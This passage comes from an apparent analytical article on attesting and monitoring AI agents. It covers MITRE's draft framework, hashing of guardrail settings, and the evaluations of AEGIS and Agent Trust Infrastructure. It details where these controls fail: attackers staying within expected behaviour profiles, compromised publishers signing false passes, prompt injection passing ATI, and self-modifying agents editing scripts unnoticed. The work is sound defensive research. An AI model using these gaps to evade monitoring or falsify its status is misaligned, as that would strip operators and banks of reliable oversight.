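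Credentials can prolong the exposure. Spina and colleagues suggest that a credential should last at most two to three times the interval between checks. A three-minute credential issued just before 12:02 would work until almost 12:05 unless somebody revoked it.

An operator can choose a shorter interval and must publish the one it uses. The draft also lets an authorised outside party request an immediate check. This would probably suit a bank better, because the bank could request one before each large payment. But the draft gives no timings, and examining a kernel can involve gigabytes of memory, so it is unclear how quickly the result would arrive.

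The 60-second interval applies mainly to the running state, which operators don't have to check. The draft offers lighter profiles that cover only the platform, or only the platform and the software images. Before relying on an operator's claim to follow the framework, a bank would need to ask which profile the operator had adopted.

A restart ends the session, and the machine must pass every active check again before anyone trusts it. A bank would then know that a payment count held in memory might be gone.

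### What the draft asks of AI systems

Under the draft, the machine hashes its guardrail settings, such as system prompts, filter rules and safety policies, when it loads them, and the appraiser compares the hashes with approved values. Spina and colleagues recommend keeping these settings in separate files so that a verifier can detect a change to one of them without comparing the whole program. For a self-modifying agent, these measurements would directly check some of the files that most need protection.

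Under MITRE's draft, a model's publisher signs a list covering its weights, its settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. Weights can exceed 100 gigabytes, so hashing them at every start would take too long. Instead, the operator stores them using encryption that detects tampering during decryption. The draft also calls for a signed list of the outside databases the system may consult, and for an alarm if it connects to any others. The draft does not yet define a format for evidence that a model's behaviour has drifted.

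These measures leave a large gap for agents because, as Spina and colleagues note, IMA can miss scripts and code generated at run time. They recommend monitoring behaviour as well, but acknowledge that an attacker who stays within the expected profile raises no alarm. The monitoring also doesn't inspect the data passing through permitted connections.

A self-modifying agent could easily fall into both gaps without intending to deceive. It often edits scripts, and a payment to the wrong account uses the same bank connection as a correct one. MITRE also excludes attacks that change only a program's data in memory, such as a payment count, so a machine could pass every check with the wrong count.

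### A reporter that hides failures

In the earlier bank example, the verifier received the measurements and compared them itself. In MITRE's design, the appraiser runs inside the enclave or right beside it, and a component called the publisher sends out only the verdict. This keeps private data in the enclave and avoids exporting gigabytes of memory. However, outsiders then depend on the appraiser, and a tampered one could sign false passes. Spina and colleagues suggest measuring the appraiser's settings too.

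They also consider a compromised publisher that hides failures, and they propose signed evidence, a heartbeat and a public log.

The publisher doesn't hold the enclave's signing keys, so the signatures are meant to prevent it from inventing results. But the publisher signs each status message with its own key, and the draft lists no key for the appraiser. It is therefore unclear what would stop a compromised publisher from signing a false pass. MITRE also assumes that nobody has stolen the hardware's attestation keys, and it leaves protection against physical attacks to the cloud provider. TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to a server can steal those keys cheaply.

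To keep a silent publisher from remaining trusted indefinitely, the heartbeat requires it to keep sending signed messages with rising numbers. Old messages don't count, and trust eventually ends if a message is missing. As MITRE acknowledges, no cryptographic method can force a compromised publisher to report a breach. The heartbeat also can't distinguish an attack from a broken network, so a host could stop an honest agent's payments by cutting the connection.

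The public log lets outsiders compare the published verdicts with what the publisher told them. A discrepancy could mean that the publisher lied, but a hardware fault can also corrupt a log, as it did with Yeti 2022. Spina and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that any discrepancy would prove "publicly and irrefutably" that the publisher lied. The draft also doesn't specify which component writes the entries. If the publisher writes them, it could log the same false verdict it gave outsiders, leaving no discrepancy to find. Even an accurate log helps only if someone reads it, as the Fina certificates showed.

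### Who sees the evidence

The draft gives different parties very different views of the same machine:

| Evidence | Cloud provider | Application's operator | End user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware report | Full | Full | Through the attested connection |
| Firmware version | Full | Full | Summary |
| Hashes and signatures of application images | None | Full | None |
| Programs started and connections made | None | Full | None |
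| Kernel checks | None | Full | None |
| Overall verdict | None | Signed verdict | Through the attested connection or a status query |

A bank dealing with somebody else's agent is in much the same position as the end user. It can learn that the agent runs in a genuine enclave and, under the draft's fullest profile, ask whether the machine is still passing. It can't see which programs ran or what the appraiser compared them with. The operator also sets the reference values for its own application and the profile of expected behaviour, so a pass may mean only that the agent satisfies rules its operator wrote. That is useful against an outside attacker but not against the operator. The bank would need to see those rules or choose an auditor who could.

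Even the hardware report can reach the bank with other companies' judgments attached. Spina and colleagues distinguish three kinds of trust anchor, the authority on which the evidence finally rests:

- **Type A:** The certificates lead directly to the chip maker, with no online service in between.
- **Type B:** The cloud provider does part of the checking and usually returns a signed result, so the verifier must trust the provider as well.
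- **Type C:** The chip maker runs a service that issues the result, so the verifier must trust it to run that service honestly as well as to make the chip.

One machine can mix these types, for example type A for its main processor and type C for its graphics processor. The draft requires the operator to disclose the type for each piece of evidence. By default, end users accept only type A, because they didn't choose the cloud provider. The draft calls this position "provider-independent", but the term overstates the independence, because the provider still controls physical access to the server, and a forged report signed with a stolen Intel key would also lead directly to Intel's certificate.

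### AEGIS and the actions an agent takes

Spina and colleagues leave attestation between AI agents to future work, but others have started on it. The Linux Foundation has taken on TRACE, an open specification, supported by AMD, Intel and Microsoft, for hardware-attested evidence about running AI agents. Two research proposals from November 2026 deal with agents that change. AEGIS checks the agent's actions instead of its code, while Agent Trust Infrastructure checks whether the agent still matches an approved configuration.

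*Attestation is All You Need* describes AEGIS, a system that receives a signed profile before a job starts. The profile lists the files, network addresses and tools that the agent may use and limits how much data it may move. A person can write the profile, choose a template or have a language model derive it from the task. A monitor in each machine's kernel records what the agent does and sends a signed summary to a central verifier every second. AEGIS can slow the agent down, cut off its access to files, or suspend or end its job, depending on how serious a violation is.

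The researchers tested four attacks in which malicious instructions hijacked an authorised agent. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after a median of about half a second. That figure mostly reflects when the attacks began, halfway through a one-second interval. With a ten-second interval, detection took five seconds. Typically, between 50 and 519 bytes left the machine before detection, which could be enough for a payment order.

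The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time. The monitor can add more overhead. It increased running time by 24% to 28% in stress tests that only opened or read files, though it slowed ordinary mixed work by around 1% to 4% in a controlled study.

AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions in six workflows, but that is a small sample. If the actions were independent, a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7% would still be consistent with the result, and an agent can take thousands of actions a day. In a separate controlled test, AEGIS missed one of the four attacks when its optional detector for known malicious instructions was off, which is the default setting.

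The profile can make files read-only and set budgets, which approximates two of the three safeguards. But AEGIS doesn't treat an action that the profile wrongly permits as a violation, and it responds to violations only after they have begun. It also relies on the kernel, the monitor and the cluster's scheduler being trustworthy. AEGIS protects the cluster's operator from a hijacked agent, but the operator controls all three of those components, so a bank that doubted the operator would need separate hardware evidence that the monitor was running with the agreed profile.

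### Agent Trust Infrastructure and the approved configuration

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) covers agents that work for different organisations and send each other requests. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents. Before an agent's model handles a request, ATI compares the model, a specified tool and a hash of the system prompt with approved values, and refuses the request if any differs. ATI also checks the sender's identity and each database action.

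The tests used 14 kinds of attack, each tried in five wordings and on five models. Without ATI, 43% of attacks failed, largely because the models refused. With every check on, 84% failed. For three kinds of attack, the researchers ran only some configurations and inferred the other results. For the 11 kinds they ran in every configuration, the share that failed rose from 40% to 80%. Legitimate tasks succeeded about as often as before, and the checks added roughly 174 microseconds to a request.

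The comparison with approved values had the clearest effect:

| Change to the agent | Stopped before adding the comparison | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Different model | 0% | 100% |
| Altered tool | 81% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% |

The first row is the most interesting because the substitute model did the job and nothing in its answers revealed the substitution. ATI didn't help against malicious instructions hidden in data, which failed about half the time with or without it. These instructions don't change the agent's configuration, so the comparison can't detect them.

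All of this took place in a simulation, where the eight organisations and the comparison ran in a single process, with no signed report or hardware evidence. The perfect scores show that the program can compare two values correctly, but they are no evidence that it would resist a dishonest host. The simulation also checked an agent only when a request first arrived, and didn't recheck other agents that the request reached later. Its audit log, like a simple hash chain, didn't detect entries deleted from the end.

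A bank would want to check the configuration of an agent that another organisation runs. Nguyen and Husain offer this check in a separate software package, but in the tests each organisation checked its own agent. In the package, the calling agent's organisation chooses the approved values, and the agent's host reports what is running. They acknowledge that the package can't detect a false report from a compromised host. The package would detect an unapproved prompt edit on an uncompromised host, but the agent's organisation could approve any edit by issuing new values.

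For a self-modifying agent, ATI's comparison would work best on the protected layer, while constraints like those in AEGIS could govern the harness. The bank and the operator would have to agree on the approved values and the constraints beforehand, and an enclave outside the operator's control would have to sign both sets of results.
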